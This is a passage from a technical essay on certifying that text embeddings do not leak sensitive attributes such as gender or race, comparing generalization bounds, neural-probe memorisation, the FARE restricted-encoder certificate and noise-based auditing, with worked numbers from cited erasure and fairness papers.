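Their experiments do measure thresholded decisions, with encouraging results. One test used BERT embeddings of Wikipedia comments and a head with one hidden layer. Without fairness training, the rate of positive decisions differed between the groups by 4.2 percentage points. LAFTR, an earlier method that trains against a neural network adversary, reduced the gap to 2.1 points, and the sigmoid IPM reduced it to 1.3. Both methods lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 79.0%. On health insurance records with a Gaussian-kernel classifier, the sigmoid IPM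 had the smallest gap on all five prediction tasks, though on one it was still 13.8 points. These figures are for particular trained heads, so they are not upper limits on the gap for other heads.

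## Why the bounds say nothing for rich neural probes

Anyone who receives the embeddings can train a small neural network on them in minutes, so the engineer's colleague asks for a certificate that covers such a network. His example has 768 inputs, one layer of 512 hidden units and a single output. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes its own weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's score is a weighted sum of the 512 outputs plus a constant. The network has 394,241 adjustable numbers, about 500 times as many as a logistic probe.

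The one-sided limit also holds for this family. With 100,000 texts and 95% confidence, no such network has a true accuracy more than 0.4 percentage points above the best training accuracy in the family. But with that many texts, the best training accuracy is 100%, however well the erasure worked. It can be lower on much larger samples, but the engineer has no practical way to prove that it is.

### A probe that can memorise the sample

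We can show by construction that this network memorises. Three hidden units with the same weights and slightly different constants can form a narrow "tent", which is positive close to a chosen hyperplane and zero everywhere else. Suppose no 769 embeddings lie on a common hyperplane, which is practically certain for distinct texts with continuous embeddings. Then we can put a hyperplane through any 768 of them and make its tent narrow enough to miss the others. The 512 hidden units give 170 tents, enough to pick out any 130,560 texts. The network can answer "woman" on those texts and "man" on all the others, or the reverse.

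In a sample of up to 261,120 texts, the smaller of the two label groups has at most 130,560 members. The network can therefore label such a sample in every possible way, so its Rademacher complexity is 1 and, by the coin-flip identity, the floor for an accuracy certificate is 100%. In larger samples, the network can still pick out 130,560 texts that have one label and give all the others the opposite label, so the floor is at least 50% plus 130,560/*n*. For a million texts, the floor is at least 63%, and lowering it to 55% would take at least 2.6 million.

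The bound is also vacuous under log loss. If the engineer clips the network's scores to between −1.85 and 1.85, the largest range possible in the linear certificate, a network that has memorised the sample still reaches a training loss of 0.146 nats. The certificate then bounds the leakage at 0.555 nats, which is more than the 0.547 nats that a probe with clipped scores can leak at most.

Very narrow tents need enormous weights, so one might hope that ordinary training never gets near this limit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that it often does. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with a single layer of 512 hidden units reached these accuracies:

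| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 50.5% |
| Random | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The test accuracies are far apart, but the training accuracies, which a leakage certificate starts from, differ by less than one point. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a deeper network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels using training settings chosen for the real labels. These results come from actual training runs, so the best training accuracy in each family is at least as high.

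*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains the reasoning that this experiment undermined. If the family were simple, training and test error would be close, so unpredictable labels would produce a high training error. A certificate depends on the same reasoning, because it uses a high training error as evidence that the labels are unpredictable.

Later research has mostly tried to explain why networks that can memorise often predict well anyway. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, stresses that the random-label result shows that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks fail to generalise. Useful bounds also need information such as the size of the weights, the geometry of the data or the behaviour of the training algorithm. A certificate can't rely on the training algorithm, because the recipient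 chooses it. Even if training tends to find networks that generalise, the family still contains the ones that memorise.

### How many texts would be enough

With enough texts, even this network can't memorise everything. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with *W* weights and *L* layers is at most of order *WL* log *W*. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is of order *WL* log(*W*/*L*), so the upper bound is close to the best possible. For a fixed number of weights, more layers allow a larger VC dimension.

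Their theorem has explicit constants, so we can apply it to the colleague's network. It shows that the VC dimension is at most 12.6 million. The tents show that it is at least 261,120. The number of weights, a common rule of thumb for the VC dimension, lies between these two bounds.

The table gives the number of texts that would *certainly* be enough under three ways of measuring capacity. The middle column is for a floor of 55% after perfect erasure. The last column is for a two-sided bound with a capacity margin of 5 percentage points.

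| Measure of capacity | Texts for a floor of 55% | Texts for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension assumed equal to the number of weights | 0.67 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Count of labellings by Bartlett and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 9.6 billion |
| Weights stored in 8 bits each | 0.44 billion | 0.44 billion |

The last row treats the family as finite. If each weight can take 256 values, there are $N = 256^{394{,}241}$ networks, and $\ln N$ is 2.19 million. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each network separately and adding up the failure probabilities gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$. Counting networks this way avoids a loss in the standard VC argument and is realistic, since many deployed networks store their weights in 8 bits.

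These numbers are upper limits, and the number of texts actually needed for a floor of 55% could be between 2.6 million and 440 million. For a logistic probe, the range is 49,000 to 1.3 million. Few organisations have even 2.6 million independent texts with reliable gender labels.

A cap on the weights does much better, if the cap is small. Let $a_j$ be the output weight of hidden unit *j* and $w_j$ its vector of input weights, and require

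$$\sum_j |a_j|\,\|w_j\|\;\le\;A$$

To include a hidden unit's constant, we can append a 1 to every embedding. I leave out the output constant. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number doesn't change the network's output, so every network within the cap is a weighted combination of units with input weights of length 1. The best match to coin flips puts all the weight on a single unit. The contraction inequality then limits the complexity of the scores to $2AX/\sqrt n$ regardless of the number of hidden units, where *X* is again the largest length of an embedding.

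With *AX* = 1.85 and 100,000 texts, the lowest training loss after perfect erasure falls by at most 0.0059 nats on average. Adding the slack of 0.0077 gives an expected certificate of at most 0.014 nats, close to the 0.012 planned for logistic probes.

Networks in ordinary use far exceed this cap. A common initialization rule draws each weight at random with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. If each embedding coordinate has variance 1, *AX* is about 1,000 before training begins. With a cap that large, the formula requires ten billion texts to guarantee a fall of no more than 0.01 nats. A network that a recipient trains in the usual way therefore falls outside any family the engineer could certify with this method. As with linear probes, the cap doesn't help bound accuracy.

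### Training stops on the wrong side

Even if the engineer accepts the small cap or collects a billion texts, the certificate still requires a proven lower limit on the training loss, which the dual value provided for logistic probes. Neural probes are usually trained by gradient descent, which moves the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the loss. The loss where it stops is at or above the minimum, so an engineer who uses it as the lower limit may understate the leakage.

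Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, show how large the error can be. They altered internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B with MiMiC, an earlier method that applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) to match the averages and covariances of the states for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Newly trained probes then recovered whether a prompt was toxic with 71.3% accuracy. When the researchers first inverted the map, new probes reached 84.9%.

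Their standard probe is a neural network with five hidden layers, and it starts by applying an affine map to its input. MiMiC is also an affine map, so the family already includes a probe that undoes MiMiC and then classifies, using different weights in the first layer. The 13.6-point gain from undoing MiMiC therefore can't come from a richer family. It comes from a better probe within the same family that training on the altered states didn't find.

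*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) gives another example. After erasure with a simplified version of their method, neural probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine, a kind of kernel classifier, recovered the concept with about 80% accuracy. The researchers then transformed the representation with functions from a kernel's feature space and trained the neural probes again, and this time the probes did about as well as the support vector machine. They concluded that the earlier probes had failed because they were hard to train. This is plausible but less clear-cut than the MiMiC result, because the transformation isn't affine and may have given the probes abilities they lacked before.

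Training many times raises the chance of finding a good probe but never proves that no better one exists. Theoretical computer scientists call the missing step *refutation*. A refutation algorithm takes a labelled sample and tries to prove that no function in a class fits the labels well. It must never report a proof when a well-fitting function exists, and it should succeed on most samples with random labels. The dual value does this for logistic probes with capped weights.

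An exact method exists for the colleague's network, but it has too many cases to be practical. If we fix which hidden units are active on which texts, and the sign of each output weight, finding the best weights is a convex problem, which a solver can handle to within a proven gap of the optimum. But a single unit can split 100,000 texts into active and inactive in up to about $10^{1960}$ ways, so the number of combinations for 512 units can have about a million digits.

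The dual value also has a counterpart for networks with the cap *A*. The tangent-line argument from the linear case gives, for any numbers $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1,

$$\min_{f\in V}\hat L(f)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(\alpha_i)\;-\;A\max_{\|u\|=1}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i y_i\max(0,\langle u,x_i\rangle)\right|$$

The problem now involves one hidden unit instead of 512. But maximizing over *u* isn't a convex problem, so a search can get stuck just as training can. If the search misses the best *u*, the right-hand side is too large and the certificate is false. The engineer would need a proven upper limit on how well a single ReLU can match the weighted labels. For a linear unit, that limit is the length of a vector, but I know of no practical way to get a tight limit for a ReLU in 768 dimensions.

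### Samples too small for any method

The obstacles so far apply to one method, which starts from the training optimum. For very rich families and small samples, we can also rule out limiting leakage with any other statistic.

Suppose V can label some set of *M* points in every possible way, and two populations have embeddings distributed uniformly over these points. In the first population, a separate coin toss decides the gender of each text, so the embeddings reveal nothing about gender. In the second, one coin toss per point decides the gender of every text at that point. V therefore contains a probe that predicts gender perfectly in the second population.

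A sample can distinguish the two populations only if some text occurs in it twice. The labels of a repeated text always agree in the second population and disagree half the time in the first. Without repeats, the labels are independent coin tosses in both. The chance of any repeat among *n* texts is at most *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*M*), which is small if *n* is far below $\sqrt M$. The patchwork argument then applies, this time with patterns that the probes in V can reproduce. Any valid upper limit therefore has to allow for perfect leakage in nearly every sample, even if nothing leaks.

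For the colleague's network, *M* is at least 261,120, which has a square root of 511. With 160 texts, the chance of a repeat is below 5%, so no method can provide certification. This leaves a wide gap between a few hundred texts, where certification is impossible, and the millions that the training optimum requires. The argument matters more for larger models. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2*n* + *d* weights can give any labels to *n* points in *d* dimensions. If recipients may train networks with about two billion weights, *M* is at least a billion, and 10,000 texts are too few for any method.

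Between these extremes, estimation can take surprisingly few texts if we know enough about the embeddings. Kong and Valiant (2018) showed in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* that in some settings, on the order of $\sqrt d$ texts are enough to estimate how well the best linear function can predict a label, while finding that function takes on the order of *d*.

A simple version shows why. Suppose the embedding coordinates have mean zero and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and the labels are +1 and −1, equally common. The linear function with the lowest squared error has the weight vector $\beta=\mathbb E[yx]$ and explains a share $\|\beta\|^2$ of the label's variance. For two different texts *i* and *j*, independence gives

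$$\mathbb E\big[y_iy_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle\big]=\|\beta\|^2$$

The average of this product over all pairs of texts therefore estimates the explained share without needing an estimate of β. After perfect erasure, its standard error is about $\sqrt{2d}/n$. With 768 coordinates and 1,000 texts, that is 0.039, even though a logistic probe without a cap would perfectly separate the 1,000 texts under almost any labelling.

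Kong and Valiant prove that this rate holds for any relation between label and embedding, as long as extreme values aren't too influential. The engineer would need to know how the coordinates are correlated, but she can estimate that from unlabelled texts, which are usually easy to get. They also prove that when the coordinates are uncorrelated, every method needs at least about $\sqrt d$ labelled texts.

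The advantage shrinks as the assumptions weaken:

- If the correlations are unknown, the label is a linear function plus independent noise and β is bounded, the required number grows like $d^{1-\sqrt\varepsilon}$ for an error of order ε. For ε = 0.01 the exponent is 0.9, so little remains of the saving.
- With no assumptions on the correlations or the size of β, no method can reliably distinguish pure noise from a perfect linear relation with fewer than some constant times *d* texts.
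- For the accuracy of the best linear *classifier*, their theorem requires Gaussian embeddings and labels that follow a logistic model, with both classes equally common.

The last condition is a poor basis for a leakage certificate. It assumes that any remaining leak has exactly the form a logistic probe can read, but an engineer erasing a concept has to worry about leaks of other forms. The theorems also leave their constants unspecified, so they show how the required number of texts grows but don't give a numerical limit that the engineer could put in a certificate.

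Their approach does cover nonlinear probes that are linear in a fixed list of features. For a 768-dimensional embedding, all products of up to two coordinates make a list of about 296,000 features, and the square root of that is only 544. The colleague's network isn't covered because training also determines its features, the 512 hidden units. If somebody fixed the hidden units in advance and let recipients train only the output weights, the network would be a linear probe on 512 features, and the engineer could certify it like any other linear probe.

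### Bounds for one trained network

*From Approximation to Emergence* reports that PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of generalization bounds, are non-vacuous for neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One might try to use such a bound to repair the certificate.

Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, explain the difference in approach. A classical bound covers every model in the family equally. A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a random choice of model. The analyst fixes a distribution *P* over models, the prior, before seeing the data. Training then leads to another distribution *Q*, the posterior, often a cloud of networks around the trained one. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every *Q* at once,

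$$L(Q)\;\le\;\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $L(Q)$ and $\hat L(Q)$ are the average true loss and average training loss of networks drawn from *Q*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far training has moved *Q* from the prior *P*. Compression bounds have a similar form. If a trained network can be compressed to a short file with little loss of accuracy, the length of the file replaces the divergence.

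These bounds give a lower limit on the accuracy of the trained network, but a certificate needs an upper limit on the accuracy of the best network in the family. If a PAC-Bayes bound shows that a gender probe has an error of at most 40%, it proves that the embeddings leak gender, because the probe is right at least 60% of the time. If the bound is 50% or more, we learn nothing about how well other networks can do. Tighter bounds of this kind would still give only lower limits on leakage.

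The inequality also holds in the other direction, with $\hat L(Q)$ minus the margin as a lower limit on $L(Q)$, and this version is more useful. Because it covers every *Q* at once, it covers every network that isn't too far from the prior. The simplest case is a fixed code, chosen in advance, that describes probes as strings of bits so that no description is the beginning of another. With probability at least 1 − δ, every probe *f* with a description of *b* bits then satisfies

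$$A(f)\;\le\;\hat A(f)+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $A(f)$ is its true accuracy and $\hat A(f)$ its accuracy on the sample. With 100,000 texts, the margin is 5 percentage points for probes of up to 717 bits, and with a million texts for up to about 7,200 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 90 weights or 900. The colleague's network needs 3.2 million bits unless somebody finds a much shorter description of it.

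This guarantee covers a whole family of probes, and it can be practical. If recipients have to submit their probes for approval, the engineer can run each short probe on the certification sample and add the margin to its accuracy. The resulting limits hold for all submissions together, even if the recipients fitted their probes to that sample. A limit on short probes that nobody has submitted would require knowing the best training accuracy among all short probes, which brings back the refutation problem. With descriptions of 717 bits, there are about $10^{216}$ candidates.

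### What erasure papers test instead

Researchers who erase concepts have no certificate for neural probes, so they attack their own representations and report how well the attacks work. Akbari and colleagues tested their erasure method, Obliviator, mainly with ten attackers per representation: a neural network with two hidden layers, trained three times, and a support vector machine with seven settings. They reported the highest accuracy among the ten, which is sensible and gives a lower bound on leakage, apart from sampling error.

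They also ran an unusual check that is closer to how a certificate works. While erasing gender from representations of short biographies, they trained a network with five hidden layers of 128 units each to predict gender, and recorded its accuracy on the *training* data. This accuracy fell to near chance as the erasure progressed. They argued that if even a flexible network can't overfit, the erasure must have made the representations of women and men overlap. Training accuracy is the right quantity to measure because the one-sided limit starts from it.

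But the network's training accuracy is only a lower limit on the best training accuracy in its family, and there is reason to doubt that it is close. A flexible family can memorise distinct points even after perfect erasure. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted labels unrelated to the images. If a probe can't fit its training labels after erasure, either it isn't flexible enough on these representations, perhaps because the erasure has squeezed the points very close together, or its training stopped early. In both cases, a probe with larger weights or a better training procedure might fit the labels better.

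Akbari and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that some classifier can probably always overfit finitely many points in a high-dimensional space, so one has to choose a probe of reasonable flexibility. A simple control that would make the check more informative is to train the same network on the same erased representations with coin-flip labels. If the network fits those labels no better than the real ones, its failure on the real labels is not evidence of anything specific to gender.

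Simai and colleagues train an encoder that produces the erased representation and a decoder that rebuilds the original from the erased representation and the concept label. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased representation is statistically independent of the concept, then no information about the concept remains and no other information is lost. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept to begin with. They state that the theorem describes representations that meet these conditions, and that training on a finite sample may not produce one. The guarantee therefore assumes that the erased representation is independent of the concept, and the evidence for this has to come from tests.

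Their main attacker is a network with five hidden layers, trained three times. They also used three other types of probe, including a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts the most common label among the closest training points. The table shows how often each probe recovered the erased concept. The last row shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

| Probe | Biographies (gender) | Tweets, mention task (race) | Tweets, sentiment task (race) |
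|---|---|---|---|
| Network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Always the more common label | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |

The race labels are guesses from the dialect of the tweet. On the mention task, nearest neighbours, one of the oldest methods in machine learning, beat the neural network by 4.4 points. Testing several types of probe clearly helps, but the highest number in each column is again only a lower limit on what can be recovered, because a fourth type of probe might score higher.

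Finally, they tested directly whether the erased representation was independent of the concept on the two tweet datasets. They measured dependence with a kernel statistic, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how large the statistic gets by chance. They ran this test on 20 separate subsamples of each size, at a level where about 5% of tests would signal dependence when there was none.

| Dataset | 1,000 texts | 2,000 texts | 5,000 texts |
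|---|---|---|---|
| Mention task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For the original embeddings, the test signalled dependence every time, even with 1,000 texts, so the erasure removed a great deal. But if the erased representations were independent of the concept, the test would signal dependence ten or more times out of 20 only about once in a hundred million attempts. Some information about race therefore remains in both datasets, so the independence that the theorem requires doesn't hold exactly. An auditor who had stopped at 1,000 texts would have found no sign of this information. The test doesn't measure how accurately a probe could predict race from what is left.

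## Restricting the representation instead of the probe

A neural network can memorise the genders of individual authors only if their texts have different representations. Suppose the engineer sorts all texts into six groups and releases only each text's group number. Every classifier, however large, must then give the same answer for all texts in a group. There are 2^6 = 64 ways to assign yes or no to six groups, so a guarantee for these 64 classifiers covers all classifiers.

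Jovanović and colleagues built FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders) on this idea. Their encoder maps each input to one of *k* outputs, and the inputs that share an output form a cell. They measure leakage by what I will call disparity, the difference between a classifier's rates of positive answers for two groups. If a classifier answers yes for 60% of women and 40% of men, its disparity is 0.20.

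If we read every yes from that classifier as a guess of "woman" and every no as a guess of "man", it is right for 60% of women and 60% of men. Its balanced accuracy, *S*, is the average of these two rates, 0.60, and the disparity is 2*S* − 1. A limit on the balanced accuracy of the best gender guesser therefore limits the disparity of every classifier, whatever its task.

### How FARE computes a certificate

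In each cell, the best guesser names the group that is over-represented there. Let $p_i$ be the share of all texts that fall in cell *i*, $w_i$ the share of women in that cell and *w* the share of women overall. The best balanced accuracy is

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\,\max\left(\frac{w_i}{2w},\;\frac{1-w_i}{2(1-w)}\right)$$

All these shares are unknown, so FARE replaces them with cautious limits from three separate samples.

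1. The training sample, on which FARE also builds the encoder, gives limits on *w*. FARE uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which rely on the exact binomial distribution. The upper limit is the largest share of women that would still produce a count this low with a chosen small probability. Reusing the training sample is safe here because *w* doesn't depend on the encoder.
2. A second sample gives Clopper-Pearson limits on $w_i$ for each cell. FARE divides the allowed failure probability by *k* so that all *k* limits hold together, an approach known as a union bound. Inserting the least favourable values into the maximum gives a limit $t_i$ for each cell.
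3. A third sample of *n* texts shows how common the cells are. FARE averages $t_i$ over these texts and adds a Hoeffding term, $(b-a)\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon_s)/(2n)}$. Here *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest $t_i$, and $\varepsilon_s$ is the failure probability of this step. The result is *S*\*, an upper limit on *S*.

The certificate is *T*\* = 2*S*\* − 1. Jovanović and colleagues allow failure probabilities of 0.005, 0.04 and 0.005 for the three steps, so all three succeed together with at least 95% probability.

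### Six cells with 1,000 texts each

Suppose the engineer trains a six-cell encoder on 20,000 texts, exactly half of them by women. The lower limit on either group's overall share is 49.0%, so she has to multiply each cell's limit by 1/(2 × 0.490) = 1.020. Her second sample has 1,000 texts in each cell.

| Cells | Women per 1,000 texts | Upper limit on the larger group's share | Limit $t_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
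| 1 and 2 | 500 and 500 | 54.3% | 0.554 |
| 3 and 4 | 520 and 480 | 56.3% | 0.575 |
| 5 and 6 | 550 and 450 | 59.3% | 0.605 |

If the third sample also has 1,000 texts per cell, the average of the $t_i$ is 0.578. The limits are so similar that the Hoeffding term adds only 0.001, which makes *S*\* 0.579 and *T*\* 0.158. With 95% confidence, no classifier that sees only the cell number has a disparity above 0.158.

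In the second sample itself, the largest possible disparity is 0.047. Most of the difference comes from the limits for the six cells, which add 0.086. Uncertainty about the overall shares adds 0.023, and the Hoeffding term adds 0.002.

The one-sided limit from the earlier sections gives a tighter result. It requires the best training accuracy in the family, which was the obstacle for linear and neural probes, but with six cells the engineer can find it by counting the majority in each. The second sample contains 3,000 texts by women and 3,000 by men, and the majority answers are right for 3,140 of them, or 52.3%. If she fixed those group sizes in advance, the one-sided limit adds 1.6 percentage points for sampling. Balanced accuracy is then at most 53.9% and disparity at most 0.078, about half of FARE's limit, at the same confidence and with no third sample. FARE's limit is looser because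 it requires all six cell limits to hold at once, while the one-sided argument needs only one inequality, for the best classifier as a whole.

### Five requirements and the results on real data

Jovanović and colleagues propose five requirements for a practical certificate:

- It holds with high probability for the sample in hand, rather than on average over samples.
- It holds at a finite sample size.
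- It makes no assumptions about the shape of the data distribution.
- It covers every classifier that a recipient might train.
- Somebody has computed it on realistic data and obtained a limit below 1, the largest possible disparity.

The certificates for logistic and kernel probes in the earlier sections don't meet the fourth requirement. FARE meets all five if the samples are drawn independently from the population the certificate describes.

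Its encoder is a decision tree, which splits the data repeatedly by asking about one feature at a time. A standard tree chooses splits that make the labels within each leaf as uniform as possible. It measures their mixture by the Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of one label. FARE's tree minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Gini}_y+\gamma\,(0.5-\mathrm{Gini}_s)$$

where *y* is the task label, *s* is the sensitive group and γ sets the priority between them. The second term favours leaves in which the two groups are evenly mixed. Each leaf becomes a cell, and recipients get the leaf's typical feature values.

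One of the resulting trees, for US census data, has six cells, one of which contains everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. A classifier trained on the six cells predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 with 75.1% accuracy and a disparity between the sexes of 0.005. Always predicting the more common answer would give 68% accuracy.

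The main test of the certificate used Health, a set of medical records with age over or under 60 as the sensitive attribute. For one FARE representation, a small neural network predicted an index of patients' other illnesses with 79.3% accuracy. The network's disparity was 26.2%, below the certified limit of 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, including larger networks, random forests and logistic regression. They trained half of them to predict age, to make them as unfair as possible. All 24 stayed below the limit, though some trained only for accuracy had a larger disparity than the first network.

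The certificate is informative, but its limit of 39.1% still allows a recipient to guess a patient's age group with a balanced accuracy of almost 70%.

The limits were often looser when the researchers used Health representations for five new tasks, each predicting a group of medical conditions. For each task, they looked for the most accurate classifier with a measured disparity of at most 0.20, and then at most 0.05.

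| Task | Certified limit (disparity ≤ 0.20) | FARE's accuracy | Best of three other methods | Certified limit (disparity ≤ 0.05) | FARE's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 0.73 | 79.3% | 79.8% | 0.57 | 78.7% |
| NEUMENT | 0.72 | 73.2% | 76.6% | 0.43 | 72.1% |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.55 | 74.4% | 78.3% | 0.12 | 69.5% |
| METAB3 | 0.48 | 69.8% | 75.0% | 0.12 | 66.1% |
| MSC2A3 | 0.48 | 67.4% | 73.0% | 0.12 | 63.0% |

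The certified limit of 0.57 is consistent with the measured disparity of 0.05 because the measurement is for a classifier that predicts a medical condition, while the limit also covers one that predicts age from the same cells.

The table also shows that, at the looser threshold, FARE was 0.5 to 5.6 percentage points less accurate than the best other method, although none of the others offered a comparable certificate. On the original tasks, FARE's most accurate classifier came within 1.5 points of one trained on the unmodified data.

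More cells improve accuracy but weaken the certificate. In one series of tests with little weight on fairness, raising the maximum number of cells from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2%. The measured disparity fell from 0.081 to 0.058, but the certified limit rose from 0.138 to 0.303. Someone who looked only at the measured disparity would conclude that the extra cells had made the representation safer.

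### Adding noise to a continuous representation

One can also keep the representation continuous and blur it, instead of limiting it to a small set of outputs. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) studies when an auditor with a finite sample can find most of the disparity that any classifier could produce.

They first prove that this can fail badly, using a construction much like the patchwork populations. An encoder has *K* equally common outputs, and a separate coin toss decides the gender at each. The auditor can only guess the gender at outputs missing from the sample of *n* texts, and a new text has probability $(1-1/K)^n$ of landing on one of those. With a million outputs and 10,000 texts, that probability is 99%, so the auditor's classifier has an average disparity of only about 0.01 when the true maximum is 1.

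An injective encoder never gives two different inputs the same output. Text encoders usually come close to being injective, since two different texts rarely get exactly the same 768 coordinates. For injective encoders, *K* can be as large as we like. So for any auditing method and any fixed sample size, there is a population in which the method detects almost none of the leakage, even though the representation leaks everything.

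Gitiaux and Rangwala trace the difficulty to the chi-squared information between input and representation. If *p*(*z*) is the overall distribution of representations and *p*(*z*|*x*) the distribution for input *x*, it is the average over inputs of

$$\int\frac{\big(p(z|x)-p(z)\big)^2}{p(z)}\,dz$$

A deterministic encoder with *K* outputs, all of which occur, has a chi-squared information of *K* − 1, so the six-cell encoder has 5. An injective encoder can have infinite chi-squared information. They prove that if this information is finite within both groups, an auditor's average shortfall is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. They also prove that deterministic encoders with infinite chi-squared information for some population have no useful guarantee across all populations, and conjecture the same for randomised encoders.

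The second result concerns the worst population, so it doesn't mean that auditing fails on every population with infinite information. They get this wrong in an example with infinitely many cells, where cell *i* holds a share 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) of the inputs and a coin toss again decides the group in each cell. Half of the inputs are in the first cell, and 10,000 observations would typically reveal the group in cells that hold about 99% of the inputs, yet they claim that every auditor's average disparity is zero.

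To make the information finite for every population, Gitiaux and Rangwala add independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate. If *R* is the largest length of a representation before the noise, σ is the noise's standard deviation and the groups have $n_0$ and $n_1$ samples, the average shortfall is at most

$$2\,e^{R^2/(2\sigma^2)}\left(\frac1{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac1{\sqrt{n_1}}\right)$$

The auditor behind this bound places a Gaussian around each sampled representation and compares the two groups' total densities at every point. The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the bound, but the ratio of *R* to σ matters enormously. With 50,000 texts per group, my calculation gives these margins:

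- 0.03 if the largest length equals the noise scale
- 0.13 if it is twice the noise scale
- 1.61 if it is three times the noise scale, which is vacuous

The printed proof gives a larger exponent than the theorem states. The theorem's bound still holds, because we can instead compare the noisy distributions with a single Gaussian centred at zero. This argument also removes the leading factor of 2, so the second margin drops to 0.066 and the third to 0.81.

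In experiments, adding noise made audits much more reliable. On one synthetic dataset, an encoder trained against a neural network, the auditor, appeared safe because the auditor's disparity was only 0.05, but a second network, the attacker, reached 0.79. With noise, the auditor reached 0.08 and the attacker 0.13, though the error in reconstructing the original data rose from 0.09 to 1.19. On a dataset of simple images, noise reduced the gap between auditor and attacker from 0.52 to 0.06 without visibly worsening reconstruction.

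In both noisy cases, the attacker still exceeded the auditor's figure, so the figure isn't an upper limit without the theorem's margin. That margin is probably too large to be useful at the noise levels that preserve accuracy. On census data, Gitiaux and Rangwala used σ = 0.015 to compare accuracy and fairness. At that noise level, even with 50,000 people per group, the printed margin would be below 1 only if no representation were longer than 0.043.

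### From an average to the sample in hand

Jovanović and colleagues object that this bound holds only in expectation. It limits the average shortfall over many hypothetical samples, but the engineer has one sample and wants to know how likely that sample is to be misleading. They also point out that finding the maximum length of a neural encoder's output is NP-hard.

Both objections are correct, but the engineer can address them. For the second, she can shorten every representation longer than *R* before adding the noise, as she did for the linear certificate. For the first, she can use McDiarmid's inequality. Because replacing one text changes only one of the auditor's Gaussians, the inequality implies that the total error in the two estimated densities rarely rises far above its average. With 50,000 texts per group and a ratio of 2, this raises the tighter margin from 0.066 to 0.082 and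 makes it hold with 95% probability. She still has to measure the auditor's own disparity on fresh texts and allow for sampling error in that measurement.

Bounds on averages remain common in this field. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026) bound the average difference between a model's disparity on its training data and its disparity in the population. Their bound covers the trained model, not every classifier that a recipient might choose. They also bound the error in estimating how much a model's outputs reveal about group membership. This second bound grows with the number of possible outputs, and they note that merging outputs tightens it but can change what the audit measures. Choosing the number of cells in FARE involves the same trade-off.

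### Which recipients a guarantee should cover

FARE's fourth requirement is the most contentious because it excludes every guarantee that is limited to a probe family. Jovanović and colleagues argue that such a guarantee offers "no protection" against recipients who use a model outside the family. The earlier example with two binary coordinates showed that this is literally true in the worst case.

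Xu and colleagues see an explicit limit on the observer as "a feature instead of a bug". They compare V-information with estimators of mutual information, which also depend on modelling assumptions, but in ways that are harder to understand. They draw a parallel with cryptography, where perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers therefore consider opponents with limited resources, and the resulting guarantees are still valuable.

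The parallel with cryptography supports some probe families much better than others. Cryptographers typically limit how much an opponent can compute, but not which kind of algorithm the opponent uses. That limit is realistic even for a determined attacker, because breaking a good cipher takes so much computation. A recipient can move beyond logistic probes in minutes, so a family of linear or kernel probes is a poor model of an adversary.

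If the representations go to customers or the public, the guarantee should cover all classifiers. The view of Xu and colleagues fits when something other than the recipient's goodwill, such as a company's own software, restricts which classifiers can be used. It also fits research on a particular kind of classifier, such as whether a linear one can recover gender from one layer of a network, which is a different question from whether any classifier can.

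Even a guarantee for all classifiers rests on the assumption that recipients see only the representation. Suppose the released number is 1 exactly when an author's gender, coded as 0 or 1, differs from an independent random bit. The number alone carries no information about gender, and FARE could certify it. But a recipient who knows the random bit from another source can work out the author's gender.

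### The cost for language-model activations

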